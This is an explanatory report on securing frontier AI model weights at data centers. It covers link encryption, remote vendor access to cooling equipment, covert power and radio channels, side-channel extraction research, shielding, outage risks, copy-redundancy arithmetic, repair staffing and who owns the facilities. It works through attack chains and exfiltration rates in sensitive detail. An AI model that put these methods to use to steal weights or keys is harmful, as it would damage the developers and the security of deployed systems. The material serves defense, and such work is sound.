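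Intelligence agencies have tapped the internal links of large technology companies. The Washington Post's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013) described MUSCULAR, a program that the US National Security Agency (NSA) ran with its British counterpart, GCHQ. The two agencies were copying entire data flows on the fiber between Yahoo's and Google's data centers from undisclosed interception points. According to MPR News' *NSA broke into Yahoo, Google data centers* (2013), the NSA had processed more than 180 million new records in 30 days and sent them to its headquarters.

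The NSA and GCHQ wanted users' data when they tapped the links between Google's and Yahoo's data centers, but the same tap would have recorded unencrypted model weights just as easily. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers* reported that both companies were working to encrypt their data better.

### What link encryption hides

The usual defense is an encryptor at each end of the link. The first encrypts all traffic before it enters the carrier's fiber. The second decrypts it and rejects any data altered in transit, so the carrier can't insert malicious code. To get past this defense, an attacker needs the keys or a flaw in one of the encryptors.

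Encryption doesn't hide which sites are exchanging data, when, or how much. A terabyte sent to each of ten sites on the same evening could reveal that the developer is about to launch a model. Regular bursts between two sites could reveal that one training run spans both. The developer can hide these patterns by filling the gaps with dummy traffic, which costs little on dedicated fiber that would otherwise sit idle.

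An attacker can also store encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break some of the methods that encryptors use to agree on a key, which would make the stored traffic readable. Newer methods should resist this, but they protect only traffic sent after a developer adopts them.

Thiergart and colleagues based their demand for two encryptors in series on an NSA principle called the "Rule of Two". If each device had a 5 percent chance of containing an exploitable flaw, and the flaws were independent, the chance that both did would be 1 in 400. But the flaws may not be independent, because two manufacturers may buy the same chip or use the same cryptographic code, and then one flaw could defeat both devices. A developer would therefore need to know which chips and cryptographic code each encryptor uses, as well as who made it.

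Each encryptor must also meet Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. The NSA certifies some encryptors to a higher standard, called Type 1, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues prefer Type 1 where the government cooperates, and list as an open question whether Level 3 is enough against the attacker they have in mind.

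The SL5 standard requires traffic from a Weight Enclave to run through hardened conduit with alarms when it leaves the Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. The US rules for secret facilities require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic. An operator can build this conduit between two buildings on one campus, but could hardly do so along hundreds of kilometers of a carrier's fiber.

### Training one model at several sites

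The SL5 standard allows offices and data centers to exchange other data over long encrypted links, but it forbids direct connections between Weight Enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encryption can secure a long link against a state. If it can't, a developer has to fit each training run into one facility or find a way to train with updates carried on encrypted drives.

Their speculative example of the second option is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at a task. Each site would train separately, and a courier would bring it the other sites' updates once a day.

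Delay is a bigger obstacle than capacity when a courier carries training updates between copies of a model. A courier who delivers one terabyte a day matches a link that runs continuously at about 93 Mbit/s, and a case of drives could hold far more. But a typical training iteration takes about a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), so a run that shares its updates after every iteration does so about 86,400 times a day. With one exchange a day, the copies would drift apart between exchanges, and it is uncertain whether a frontier model could still learn well.

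An intruder who controls the machines at one end of a fast link between enclaves could use it to take the weights out of the other enclave at the link's full speed, however good the encryption. The cap on all other traffic leaving that enclave would then do little to protect the weights. Thiergart and colleagues are therefore right to treat such a link as more than an encryption problem.

### Remote support for cooling and power equipment

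In late 2013, thieves stole tens of millions of payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. They got in with login details they had stolen from a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor. The contractor said it used its connection to Target for billing, contracts and project management, not to control cooling equipment. The case is therefore evidence that any supplier's account can be dangerous if the customer's internal networks let an intruder move from it to something valuable, but poor evidence that attackers can break in through a chiller.

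At a data center, the supplier's connection may lead to the equipment itself. Manufacturers of chillers, pumps and batteries often offer remote support, so that their engineers can look at a fault and change settings without traveling to the site. An attacker who wanted to reach the weights this way would need several things to go wrong for the operator:

1. The attacker steals an engineer's login or takes over the manufacturer's support system.
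2. The building's control network has a connection to the servers' management network.
3. A BMC on that network has a weak password or an unpatched flaw.
4. The host handles the weights or their key in plaintext.

The second condition is what makes a cooling supplier a confidentiality dependency. It can arise for ordinary reasons. An operator may want one screen that shows both server temperatures and pump speeds, or may save money by putting every device with a "management" port on the same switches. Liquid cooling gives operators another reason to do this, because pumps and leak detectors now sit in or beside the racks.

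The support connection determines how much data could leave. Some equipment comes with a cellular modem, which bypasses the site's firewall and its cap on outgoing traffic. At 10 Mbit/s, a modem could send a one-terabyte model in just over nine days, or a copy compressed to one bit per parameter in about 28 hours. Operators should therefore check equipment for modems when it arrives and remove any they find.

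Separate networks close the route most reliably. The power and cooling controls get their own switches and cables, and no computer connects to both networks. Dividing one set of switches into virtual networks is weaker, because an administrator's mistake can undo the separation. The operator can also keep the support connection off until help is needed, limit each session to one machine, and have an employee watch.

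A data diode that points outward goes further. The manufacturer's engineers can see temperatures and fault codes but can't send anything back, so someone on site has to make the changes they recommend. Data can still leave through the diode. Suppose 10,000 sensors each send a 32-bit reading every ten seconds, or 32,000 bit/s in total. An intruder who could replace all those readings with stolen data would need about eight years to send a terabyte and about a year to send the compressed copy, but less than a hundredth of a second to send a key. An outward diode is therefore a good defense against a dishonest cooling supplier, but the control network still must not have access to the keys.

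Cooling controls can mostly run without data from the servers, because sensors in the pipes measure how much heat the coolant is carrying. Advance notice of a sudden rise in load would help, since hot coolant becomes a problem within seconds. A one-way link from the servers could provide that notice by sending only one number per rack.

Buildings with separate control networks may still share pipes, cables and fire suppression. Thiergart and colleagues say it is an open question how far to isolate such shared systems between Red Zones.

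### Malware that signals through power and radio

Malware on a server with no outside network connection can still send data by changing something physical that a receiver can measure, such as the current the server draws.

In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) used malware to send data out through a computer's power line by raising and lowering the processor's workload. A receiver clamped around the computer's power cable picked up 1,000 bit/s, but the rate fell to 10 bit/s at the building's main electrical panel. At 10 bit/s, sending a terabyte would take about 25,000 years, and sending a 256-bit key would take about 26 seconds. US limits on electrical noise from computers don't prevent the attack because the limits start at 150 kHz and the malware's signals are below 24 kHz.

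A data center's electrical panel would be a worse place to eavesdrop, since it mixes the current of thousands of servers. But malware on many accelerators could act together, and *Bit2Watt* (2026) suggests that an attacker could encode bits in the strength or frequency of the power swings that graphics processors cause. If malware controlled a whole training run and could send one bit a second in a signal readable at the utility's meter, it would need about four minutes to send a key and about 250,000 years to send the weights. A key could then leak through the electric utility, but the attacker would already need a copy of the encrypted weights and malware with access to the key.

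Radio signals are faster but do not travel far. *RAMBO* (2024) describes malware that makes a computer's memory transmit hundreds of bits per second to a nearby receiver, enough to send a key in a second or two. Guri and colleagues also list earlier experiments with fan noise, heat, indicator lights and the infrared lamps on security cameras. The cameras could exchange data with a receiver hundreds of meters away.

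In practice, attackers have used simpler means. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) cites the security company ESET's count of more than 15 publicly documented toolkits for attacking isolated networks, all of which moved data on USB media. A technician's USB drive therefore deserves more of an operator's attention than radio signals from memory chips. A site with strict control over USB drives would still have to consider the other channels, since an attacker who couldn't use a drive would have more reason to try them.

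### What an eavesdropper can learn without malware

A passive eavesdropper only measures what the hardware gives off during normal work. This is harder to detect than malware, but the eavesdropper can't choose what the signal contains. Current methods are good at recognizing the type of work, fairly good at recovering a model's architecture and very poor at recovering its weights.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 accelerator. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues tried to recognize training from the power draw of a whole facility, which rises and falls about once a second as training alternates between heavy calculation and communication.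 In simulated data, a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of training runs that operators were not trying to hide, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Training may be harder to detect at real sites.

Both teams want to help inspectors verify agreements about AI, but a utility or a spy could use the same measurements to learn when a company is training. In small-scale experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, only one strategy for hiding the pattern in software reliably evaded their method in short recordings, and it needed 93 to 267 percent more computing to train a model equally well. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87 percent of runs that used this strategy.

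An eavesdropper with access to a single machine can learn more. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues recovered a network's structure with a $3 magnetic sensor on a graphics processor's power cable. In 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered network structure from up to 6 meters away, and through walls, by recording radio signals from five models of consumer graphics processor. They identified the boundaries between layers with 97.6 percent accuracy and the settings of each layer with 94 percent accuracy. A company might consider its architecture a valuable secret, but learning it does not give a thief the weights.

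Recovering weights requires far more measurements. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes BarraCUDA, an attack on the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia computer. The attackers needed a probe right next to the chip, knowledge of the model's architecture and the ability to choose its inputs. They recorded about 15 million measurements over ten days.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of weights in a GPU's electromagnetic emissions at a greater distance. They placed an antenna 100 cm from an Nvidia RTX 4090, with a pane of glass in between, while the GPU ran a language model with about one billion parameters. After two million measurements, they could narrow down the value of one weight in each of three matrices, but only by assuming they already knew the seven weights before it. They concluded that exploiting the leak at this distance is not yet practical.

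Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, give reasons to think that the difficulty is fundamental. They simulated an attacker who measures power with no noise at all, and compared several image-recognition models with AES, a standard encryption method:

| Target | Measurements needed without noise |
|---|---|
| AES key | Fewer than 10 |
| Simple model with 8 layers | 5,000 |
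| VGG-11, with 11 layers | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18, with 21 layers | More than 200,000 |

For the models, the figures are for a copy that performs about as well as the original. An exact copy takes far more measurements.

Two features of neural networks cause the difference. A computer rounds the running total as it adds up many products, so several possible values of a weight can lead to the same total, and the attacker can't tell which is right. The data also varies less in deeper layers, because the network discards details that don't matter for its answer, so the attacker has fewer differences to compare. The number of measurements needed grew exponentially with the number of layers but seemed to depend little on the number of weights. With a realistic amount of noise, even the first layer took more than ten million measurements.

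Frontier models have many more layers than ResNet-18 and run on many accelerators at once, so these methods are very unlikely to let someone passively steal a whole frontier model from outside the building. The comparison with AES suggests that keys are at greater risk, so an attacker who gets a probe close to the chip that decrypts the weights would do better to target the key. Chips that store important keys need their own protection against such measurements because shielding the room does not provide it.

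### Shielding and power conditioning

Shielding is a continuous metal enclosure that reflects and absorbs radio waves. It works against both passive eavesdropping and malware that transmits by radio, and Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop the leak they measured from a distance. Shielding would not stop an attacker who can hold a probe against the chip inside the enclosure.

Doors, cables and pipes are the weak points in the shielding, because any gap can let waves out and metal can conduct a signal through the wall. Thiergart and colleagues require every opening for power, ventilation and fire suppression to keep the shielding intact. They prefer to design the shielding into the building from the start, and have not yet decided whether racks need to meet the full government specification or whether a weaker one would do.

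Low-frequency magnetic fields are harder to block. Guri and colleagues cite earlier work in which malware used a processor to create fields that passed through metal shielding. These fields weaken rapidly with distance, so an operator can reduce the risk by keeping strangers and their devices several meters from the racks.

Thiergart and colleagues also require dedicated power conditioning, so that nobody outside can learn about the computing from the power line. An electrical filter lets through the 50 or 60 Hz current that the equipment needs and weakens faster variations, including many of the frequencies malware could use. It can't remove slow variations in the site's power consumption, so the operator also needs batteries or capacitors that absorb energy when the load falls and release it when the load rises.

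Smoothing power swings that repeat about once a second takes little storage. A 10 MW surge that lasts half a second contains about 1.4 kWh, although the equipment must deliver that energy very quickly. Hiding a long training run that adds 100 MW to the site's demand would require a battery to supply 100 MWh for every hour of concealment. Power conditioning can therefore keep a key from reaching a utility's meter, but the utility will still know that the site is busy.

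### Security during an outage

An attacker might cause an outage, or wait for one, to get past a site's defenses. A total loss of power protects the weights at first, because the accelerators' memory soon loses its contents and the disks should hold only ciphertext. A partial failure is more dangerous, since contractors may come in to repair the cooling while nearby servers are still running with the weights loaded.

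Emergency access helps an attacker who has already recruited someone at the contractor, or who knows which company the operator will call. Someone let in this way could remove a drive or tamper with a server. The weakness is well documented. Aligned Data Centers keeps emergency access to its customers' space, and unlicensed firms moved the batteries at Daejeon even though that work was planned. An attacker could plausibly use such access to steal weights, but neither example involved a theft.

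An escort rule that managers suspend for urgent repairs offers little protection against an attacker who can cause equipment to fail. The operator can reduce the need for emergency access by putting pumps, batteries and switchgear outside the server halls. For equipment that has to be inside, it can vet several contractors in advance and keep enough escorts on call.

A power failure could also plausibly give intruders a way in by disabling the alarms. Door sensors, cameras and the lines that connect them to the guards all need power, and some electric locks release when the power fails so that people can escape. An attacker would need people nearby, ready to enter while the alarms are down. Separate batteries for the alarm system make this much harder. The guards should also treat a sensor that stops reporting as an alarm and go to look, because responding quickly doesn't help if the signal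 never reaches them.

The third opening is a hurried move to another site. Companies move their systems in a crisis, as most AWS customers in the damaged Gulf regions did after the drone strikes. A developer in that position might load its weights at a rented site that has no shielding, no cap on outgoing traffic and no confidential computing. An attacker who already had access there could then copy the whole model out over the network. It is no more than plausible that an attacker would disable the main site to force such a move, but doing so would suit a patient state that had failed to get in.

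A developer can choose its backup site in advance and protect it as well as the main site. It can also set its key-management server to release keys only to listed machines at approved sites, so that nobody can start the model elsewhere under pressure. If the main link fails and traffic switches to a backup satellite or cellular connection without encryption or a cap on data transfer, its carrier becomes a route to the weights. An encryptor that blocks all traffic when it fails prevents this, as long as staff do not bypass it to get the site back online.

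## Where protecting the weights makes the site harder to keep running

Escort rules, closed networks and strict key servers make the weights harder to steal, but they also slow repairs. A developer that keeps a copy of the weights at a backup site can recover sooner from an outage, though this creates a second place where thieves could steal them.

### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose a developer keeps *n* usable copies of its weights at separate sites. Each copy has a chance *q* of being unavailable at any given moment and a chance *p* of being stolen within a year. If the sites fail independently, the chance that every copy is unavailable is *q*^*n*, and the chance that at least one is stolen within a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table assumes that *p* and *q* are both 2 percent.

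| Copies | All unavailable | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.0000003% | 9.6% |

A second copy of the weights lowers the chance of total unavailability by about two percentage points and raises the chance of theft by the same amount. A third copy lowers the chance of unavailability by only 0.04 points more but raises the chance of theft by another 1.9 points. The third copy is a poor trade, especially since theft, unlike an outage, is permanent.

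Security advice tends to favor keeping few copies of the weights. RAND (2024) told developers to centralize all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights in the data center that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors can monitor how people use the model.

Shared causes of failure change both results. Suppose that half a percentage point of each copy's 2 percent risk comes from something that affects all three copies at once, such as a faulty software update or a single administrator account. The chance that all three are unavailable rises from 0.0008 percent to about 0.5 percent, more than 600 times as high. The chance of theft falls slightly, from 5.9 to 4.9 percent, because some of the thefts now overlap. If the copies shared every cause, the chance of theft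 and the chance that all three are unavailable would both be 2 percent, the same as for a single copy.

The lower theft figure does not justify running every site from one account. It is calculated with each copy's own risk held at 2 percent, but an account that opens three sites gives an attacker a new way into each.

Encryption eases the conflict much more. Suppose only one site runs the model and the other two store encrypted copies. A thief who takes a backup then also needs the key, which the developer keeps somewhere else. If the place that holds the key also has a 2 percent chance of being unavailable and a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the figures are:

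| Arrangement | All unavailable | Weights stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Three usable copies | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| One running copy and two encrypted backups, with one key holder | 0.04% | 2.1% |
| The same, with the key split among three holders | 0.003% | 2.0% |

In the last row, any two of the three holders can rebuild the key, but one alone learns nothing useful. The developer can therefore lose one holder without losing the key, and a thief must corrupt two holders to steal it. The risks of loss and theft each fall from 2 percent to about 0.12 percent. Thiergart and colleagues list this kind of split knowledge as one way to enforce two-person approval for operations on protected models.

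An encrypted backup protects a model's weights, but it isn't enough to restore service. The developer also needs accelerators at the backup site to answer requests, and loading the weights there creates another running copy to guard.

### How often a large cluster breaks

Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B is the usual historical reference for how often large training runs are interrupted. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 accelerators, or about one every three hours.

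A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a recurring job on about 32,000 accelerators. At eight accelerators per server, that is about nine a day on a cluster twice the size of Llama 3's. The rate per server was roughly 40 percent lower than Llama 3's.

Hardware caused 78 percent of these newer interruptions. Accelerator memory was the largest single cause, at 23 percent, followed by faults in devices attached to the server's internal connections, at 18 percent. Cooling caused only 2 of the 678 interruptions. Newer chips don't necessarily fail less often. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100 accelerators had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors as older A100s, possibly because the H100s have more memory.

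The rate at 100,000 accelerators is less certain. Scaling up the 2.3 figure gives about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give one every 18 minutes, or 80 a day, and *From Detection to Recovery* cites an estimate of one every 30 minutes. Very large clusters may have problems that smaller ones lack, so a planner should allow for the whole range.

Salpekar and colleagues found that when every failure stops the entire cluster, recovery at this size could take 10 of every 18 minutes, leaving 44 percent of the time for training. They divided the cluster into groups of thousands of accelerators, with each group training its own replica of the model. When a server fails, only its group stops, and that group later fetches the current state from the others. This raised effective training time to 80 percent.

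The groups may be in different buildings, so the method also puts complete, working copies of the weights in several places. The 5.9 percent in the first table would overstate the added risk if the same administrators and network serve every building. But a developer that follows the SL5 standard could not spread the groups out this way, because the standard confines each Weight Enclave to one facility.

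### Staff hours for two-person repairs

Many interruptions can be resolved without a visit to the rack. *Leto* reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 percent in a study of a 256-accelerator cluster. However, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor.

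None of these sources gives repair hours, so the following estimate rests on assumptions:

- The site has 100,000 accelerators in 12,500 servers.
- Interruptions occur at 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day, and hardware causes 78 percent of them.
- Half of the hardware failures need someone at the rack, which makes 11.2 visits a day.
- A visit takes one technician two hours at an ordinary site.
- Entry checks, tool inspection and logging add half an hour for everyone at a protected site.
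- A full-time employee works 1,700 hours a year.

| Who goes to the rack | Staff hours per visit | Extra hours per day | Extra full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technician, ordinary site | 2 | None | None |
| Two fully vetted employees | 5 | 34 | 7 |
| An outside engineer with two fully vetted employees | 7.5 | 62 | 13 |

The last row follows a strict reading of the SL5 rules, in which an outside engineer does not count as one of the two authorized people. If IBM's percentages refer to servers, this site would have 8 to 21 failures a day, so 11.2 visits is a reasonable middle figure. If training were interrupted every 18 minutes, the site would need about 20 to 37 extra staff. The estimate leaves out planned maintenance and faults that don't interrupt training.

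Even 37 more salaries are a small expense for a cluster of this size. Finding and keeping people who can pass the vetting is probably harder than paying them. If a failed server waits three days on average for a vetted pair, about 34 servers will be out of use at any time, or 94 at the higher failure rate. Either number is less than 1 percent of the cluster. A developer can cover the gap with standby servers, which Salpekar and colleagues also use to avoid waiting up to five minutes for replacement hardware.

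Spare servers don't help when a shared pump or switchboard fails, because the whole hall may depend on it. The coolant can overheat before an escort arrives, so a protected site needs two vetted people present at all hours. Filling both posts takes about ten people.

### Remote vendor support or a closed network

According to an op-ed in CyberScoop, data centers' safety functions now run through control systems with remote access. An engineer who can connect remotely may diagnose a failed chiller in minutes. Closing the connection removes a possible route for an attacker, but the engineer then has to travel to the site and wait for an escort.

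Suppose a site has two faults a year that its own staff can't fix, and that each takes eight hours to fix with a visit but would take one hour with a remote session. The closed network adds 14 hours of downtime a year, or 0.16 percent of the year. If each fault stops all 100,000 accelerators, the loss is about $2.8 million a year at the rate of $2 per accelerator-hour used earlier. That is a reasonable price for a developer worried about a state attacker, and training local staff and storing parts on site would reduce it.

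Whether to allow remote access also depends on the system. Server management should stay closed to it because a BMC may give an intruder a way to the weights. Cooling controls on a truly separate network can't expose the weights in the same way, so supervised remote sessions are easier to justify there, though the developer would still be accepting a greater risk of sabotage.

### Fast firmware patches or verified ones

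A known flaw in a BMC is a reason to patch at once. But new firmware can contain a fault or a backdoor, and installing it everywhere in one night exposes every machine to the same failure, so redundancy no longer helps. Even an ordinary firmware bug can do serious damage. In Meta's cluster, one caused a growing number of solid-state drives to stop accepting new data.

Thiergart and colleagues require signed code in a Weight Enclave and ban interactive coding environments there. The ban would slow some repairs considerably. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. They also built a tool that repeats the same training on different servers and compares the results. Engineers inside an enclave could not write such a tool during an investigation, so a developer should have a broad set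 of diagnostic tools signed before it needs them.

Operators usually compromise by updating in stages. If the operator starts with 1 percent of the servers, a bad release disables 125 machines instead of 12,500. How long the operator should wait before updating the rest depends on who can reach the flaw. If only two guarded consoles can connect to the servers' baseboard management controllers, a two-week test is defensible. If a customer can reach the flaw from a rented server, the operator should patch within days or disconnect the affected machines.

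Attestation makes this process easier to get wrong, because the key server rejects firmware that the developer has not approved. The developer has to approve the new version before the rollout, or updated servers can't load the model. It also has to withdraw approval of the old version afterwards, or an attacker can reinstall the flawed firmware and still get the key.

### Systems that unlock or stay locked

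Engineers call a system "fail-open" if it grants access when it breaks and "fail-closed" if it denies access. A door should fail open from the inside so that people can always get out, but it can fail closed from the outside.

Key servers should fail closed, meaning they withhold keys when they can't check an attestation. Otherwise, an attacker could disable the check and then ask for the key. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes a strict example, the Weight Custody Manifest from the confidential computing company OPAQUE. Its key broker checks signatures, certificates, revocation status, and the freshness of the request. If any check fails, the broker withholds the key. The model's owner can also withdraw access later, so someone who takes over the broker could shut the model down.

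Servers that are already running may keep working for some time after a key server breaks, because attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A public service might lose only about 0.23 percent of its servers a day, if each server works independently and none can restart without the key server. A training run on 100,000 accelerators would probably stop within an hour, because it would soon have to restart with a replacement server, which couldn't get a key.

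A site-wide power failure is the worst case because every server will request a key at about the same time when power returns. The key server must start first, and it can't depend on a password or key stored on one of the machines waiting for it. Nvidia also offers attestation checks as a remote service, but a site isolated from the internet can't reach it. Such a site needs its own verifier and a safe way to bring in updated lists of revoked certificates.

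Two-person approval can also delay the response to an emergency. In guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce, NIST asks organizations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety demands an immediate response. One solution is to let any one person cut the power, close a valve or revoke a key, but require two people to release a key. This lets a single malicious employee cause an outage, but an outage is usually a smaller loss than theft of the weights.

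### Hardware that erases its keys

Tamper-responsive hardware erases its secrets when its sensors detect an intrusion, such as an opened cover or an abnormal voltage or temperature. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) pointed to self-destructing circuits as a way to protect accelerators from a data center's own staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing on them inside one sealed boundary.

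An attacker who can set off the sensors can use them to stop the site. A technician might shut down one machine at a time by loosening covers. Someone who controls the cooling or power equipment might shut down a whole hall at once, if the hardware treats overheating or a voltage swing as an attack. An accident could have the same effect.

The severity of the outage depends on which key the hardware erases. If it erases only the key to the model, the machine can request another after staff have inspected it. If it also erases the identity key that the manufacturer installed, the accelerator can no longer authenticate itself, and the operator may have to replace it. With 100,000 accelerators and one false alarm per thousand devices a year, the operator would lose only 100 devices a year, but if 10,000 devices in one hall shared a trigger, one false alarm could set the developer back months.

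Designers can limit needless erasure by having the hardware shut down at moderately high temperatures and erase its identity key only on strong evidence that someone has opened the package. If the threshold for erasure is too high, a thief could try to tamper with the hardware without reaching it. If the developer keeps encrypted copies of the model elsewhere, frequent erasure puts its computing time at risk but not the model.

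### What RAND's secure inference data center gives up

RAND's 2026 design for highly secure inference data centers goes further than any of these compromises. It covers only sites that run finished models, and it aims for SL5. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and links them with one-way data diodes. The most critical components have as few features as possible, and engineers check them with formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs that a design behaves as specified.

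The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND therefore recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot deployments, and says developers could build them today with proven technologies. It also calls for detailed design and prototyping, so its claim is based on the maturity of the components rather than on a working site.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, set out a similar list of trades in a presentation. Comer works at RAND, though the slides don't link the work to the later report. They chose:

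- intermittent availability, for users who can tolerate delay
- fixed software and no networking
- custom equipment built for one purpose
- restricted deliveries of physical goods
- as few people on site as possible

Comer and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside".

Spare hardware can make up for some of the lost physical access. At the failure rate in the staffing estimate, about 0.09 percent of servers would need hands-on repair each day, so a site that nobody entered for 90 days would lose about 8 percent of its servers. An operator could install 10 percent more servers than it needed and send in a vetted team every three months. This plan assumes that inference wears out hardware about as fast as training does, and that no shared pump or switch fails between visits.

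The other losses are harder to offset by spending more. If the software is kept fixed, the operator can't quickly correct a fault or adapt the system to a new kind of request. Limited connectivity prevents a model from searching the web or working in a customer's files. RAND noted in its 2024 report that common commercial uses need high availability online, which restricts how far a developer can isolate its models.

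An intelligence agency that analyzes documents overnight could accept all of these limits. They may suit a disaster agency less well, because it may need an answer within minutes and may want the model to use the latest reports. Its site would need more availability than Comer and Young's tradeoffs allow, probably through a second facility, and the operator would then have to guard another running copy of the model.

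## Which dependencies owning the facility removes

At a rented site, a developer needs another company's cooperation to enforce an escort rule or close a management network. Whether owning the site removes that need depends on what "owning" includes, because one company may own the building while another owns the servers and a third employs the people who repair them.

### Six powers

Ownership combines six powers, and a developer can acquire most of them separately:

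1. Title to the land and building lets the owner decide how to build the walls and doors, who holds the emergency keys and whether to renew a lease.
2. Title to the servers lets the owner open, inspect, move, sell or scrap them.
3. Employing the staff means choosing, vetting and dismissing the people who enter the halls.
4. Administering the management plane means holding the BMC passwords and deciding which firmware the servers run.
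5. Contracting for power and fiber means choosing the routes and negotiating with the utility and the carriers.
6. Choosing hardware suppliers means deciding whose accelerators, servers and network cards to buy.

Four common arrangements divide these powers differently. In a public cloud, the developer rents computing from a provider that serves many customers. In a reserved campus, the provider dedicates the whole site to one customer. In a leased building, the developer brings its own servers and staff, and a landlord supplies the space, power and cooling. At a self-owned, self-operated site, the developer does everything it doesn't contract out. The table shows who usually holds each power, though contracts vary.

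| Power | Public cloud | Dedicated campus | Leased building | Self-owned site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and building | Provider or its landlord | Provider or its landlord | Landlord | Developer |
| Servers | Provider | Provider | Developer or its lender | Developer or its lender |
| Staff | Provider | Provider | Developer in the server halls, landlord elsewhere | Developer |
| Management plane | Provider | Provider, unless the contract gives it to the developer | Developer | Developer |
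| Power and fiber | Provider | Provider | Landlord for power, often the developer for fiber | Developer |
| Hardware suppliers | Provider | Provider, sometimes with the developer's advice | Developer | Developer |

### Who holds these powers at real sites

SpaceXAI comes closest to the self-owned arrangement. xAI and SpaceX merged to form it in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*, and in May Elon Musk said it was training the next Grok model at its Colossus 2 site. But SpaceXAI also leases all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site with over 220,000 accelerators and 300 MW of capacity, to its rival Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. The deal also covers capacity at Colossus 2, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), which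 cites SpaceX's stock-market filing. SpaceXAI may therefore have to protect its weights from a tenant even at a site it owns.

Meta runs its own data centers but also leases others. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reported that Meta had moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet. That figure does not show which of the six powers Meta's landlords keep.

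OpenAI has an alliance with Oracle for 4.5 GW of capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans*. Some of OpenAI's computing also involves Crusoe, which builds data centers. An outsider can't tell from the capacity figures whose administrators hold the BMC passwords or whose technicians open the servers.

Anthropic uses or plans to use all three kinds of rented site. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* lists cloud agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft alongside the Colossus deal. Anthropic (2025) announced $50 billion of data centers in Texas and New York, which it is building with the cloud company Fluidstack. Anthropic's description of these sites as "custom built" does not establish who owns or administers the servers.

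Four companies share control of another planned site, in Nueces County, Texas. According to *Anthropic signs $35B cloud deal with Nvidia-backed provider* (De Andres, 2026), Hut 8 is building the 350 MW facility, Nvidia holds the lease, and the cloud provider Lambda will sell Anthropic the computing capacity. Nvidia also supplies Lambda's chips and has invested in Lambda. Anthropic would therefore depend on Nvidia for the chips' firmware and, indirectly, for the right to use the building.

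Theseus Infrastructure is harder to classify. Dina reported in August 2026 that funds run by Macquarie Asset Management and the Singaporean investor GIC will own it, and that it will develop, operate and lease data centers for Anthropic alone. The sites will count as leased buildings if "operate" covers only power and cooling, but as dedicated campuses if it also covers the servers, in which case Theseus's staff could get much closer to the weights. The announcement gave no locations, sizes or dates.

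Anthropic has also signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements to lease US data centers with a combined capacity of over 1 GW, according to Austin Globe's *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*. It plans to operate these sites itself. They would provide a small part of its computing, since its agreement with Amazon alone covers up to 5 GW.

These companies have mostly disclosed financial figures and power capacity. They have good reason to keep passwords, staffing and escort rules secret, so outsiders can judge only roughly which dependencies their sites have.

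### What each arrangement changes

The next table shows which party the developer depends on in the public cloud, and the other columns show what changes from that baseline. "Moved" means that the developer's own staff or contractors take over the role, and "new" means that the developer gains a direct dependency it did not have before.

| Dependency | Public cloud | Dedicated campus | Leased building | Self-owned site |
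|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's administrators | Provider's staff | Unchanged | Moved | Moved |
| Other tenants | Provider's other customers | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Server technicians | Provider's staff and contractors | Unchanged | Moved | Moved |
| Guards and building staff | Provider's staff and contractors | Unchanged | Unchanged | Moved |
| Developer's own employees | Anyone with access to the weights | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
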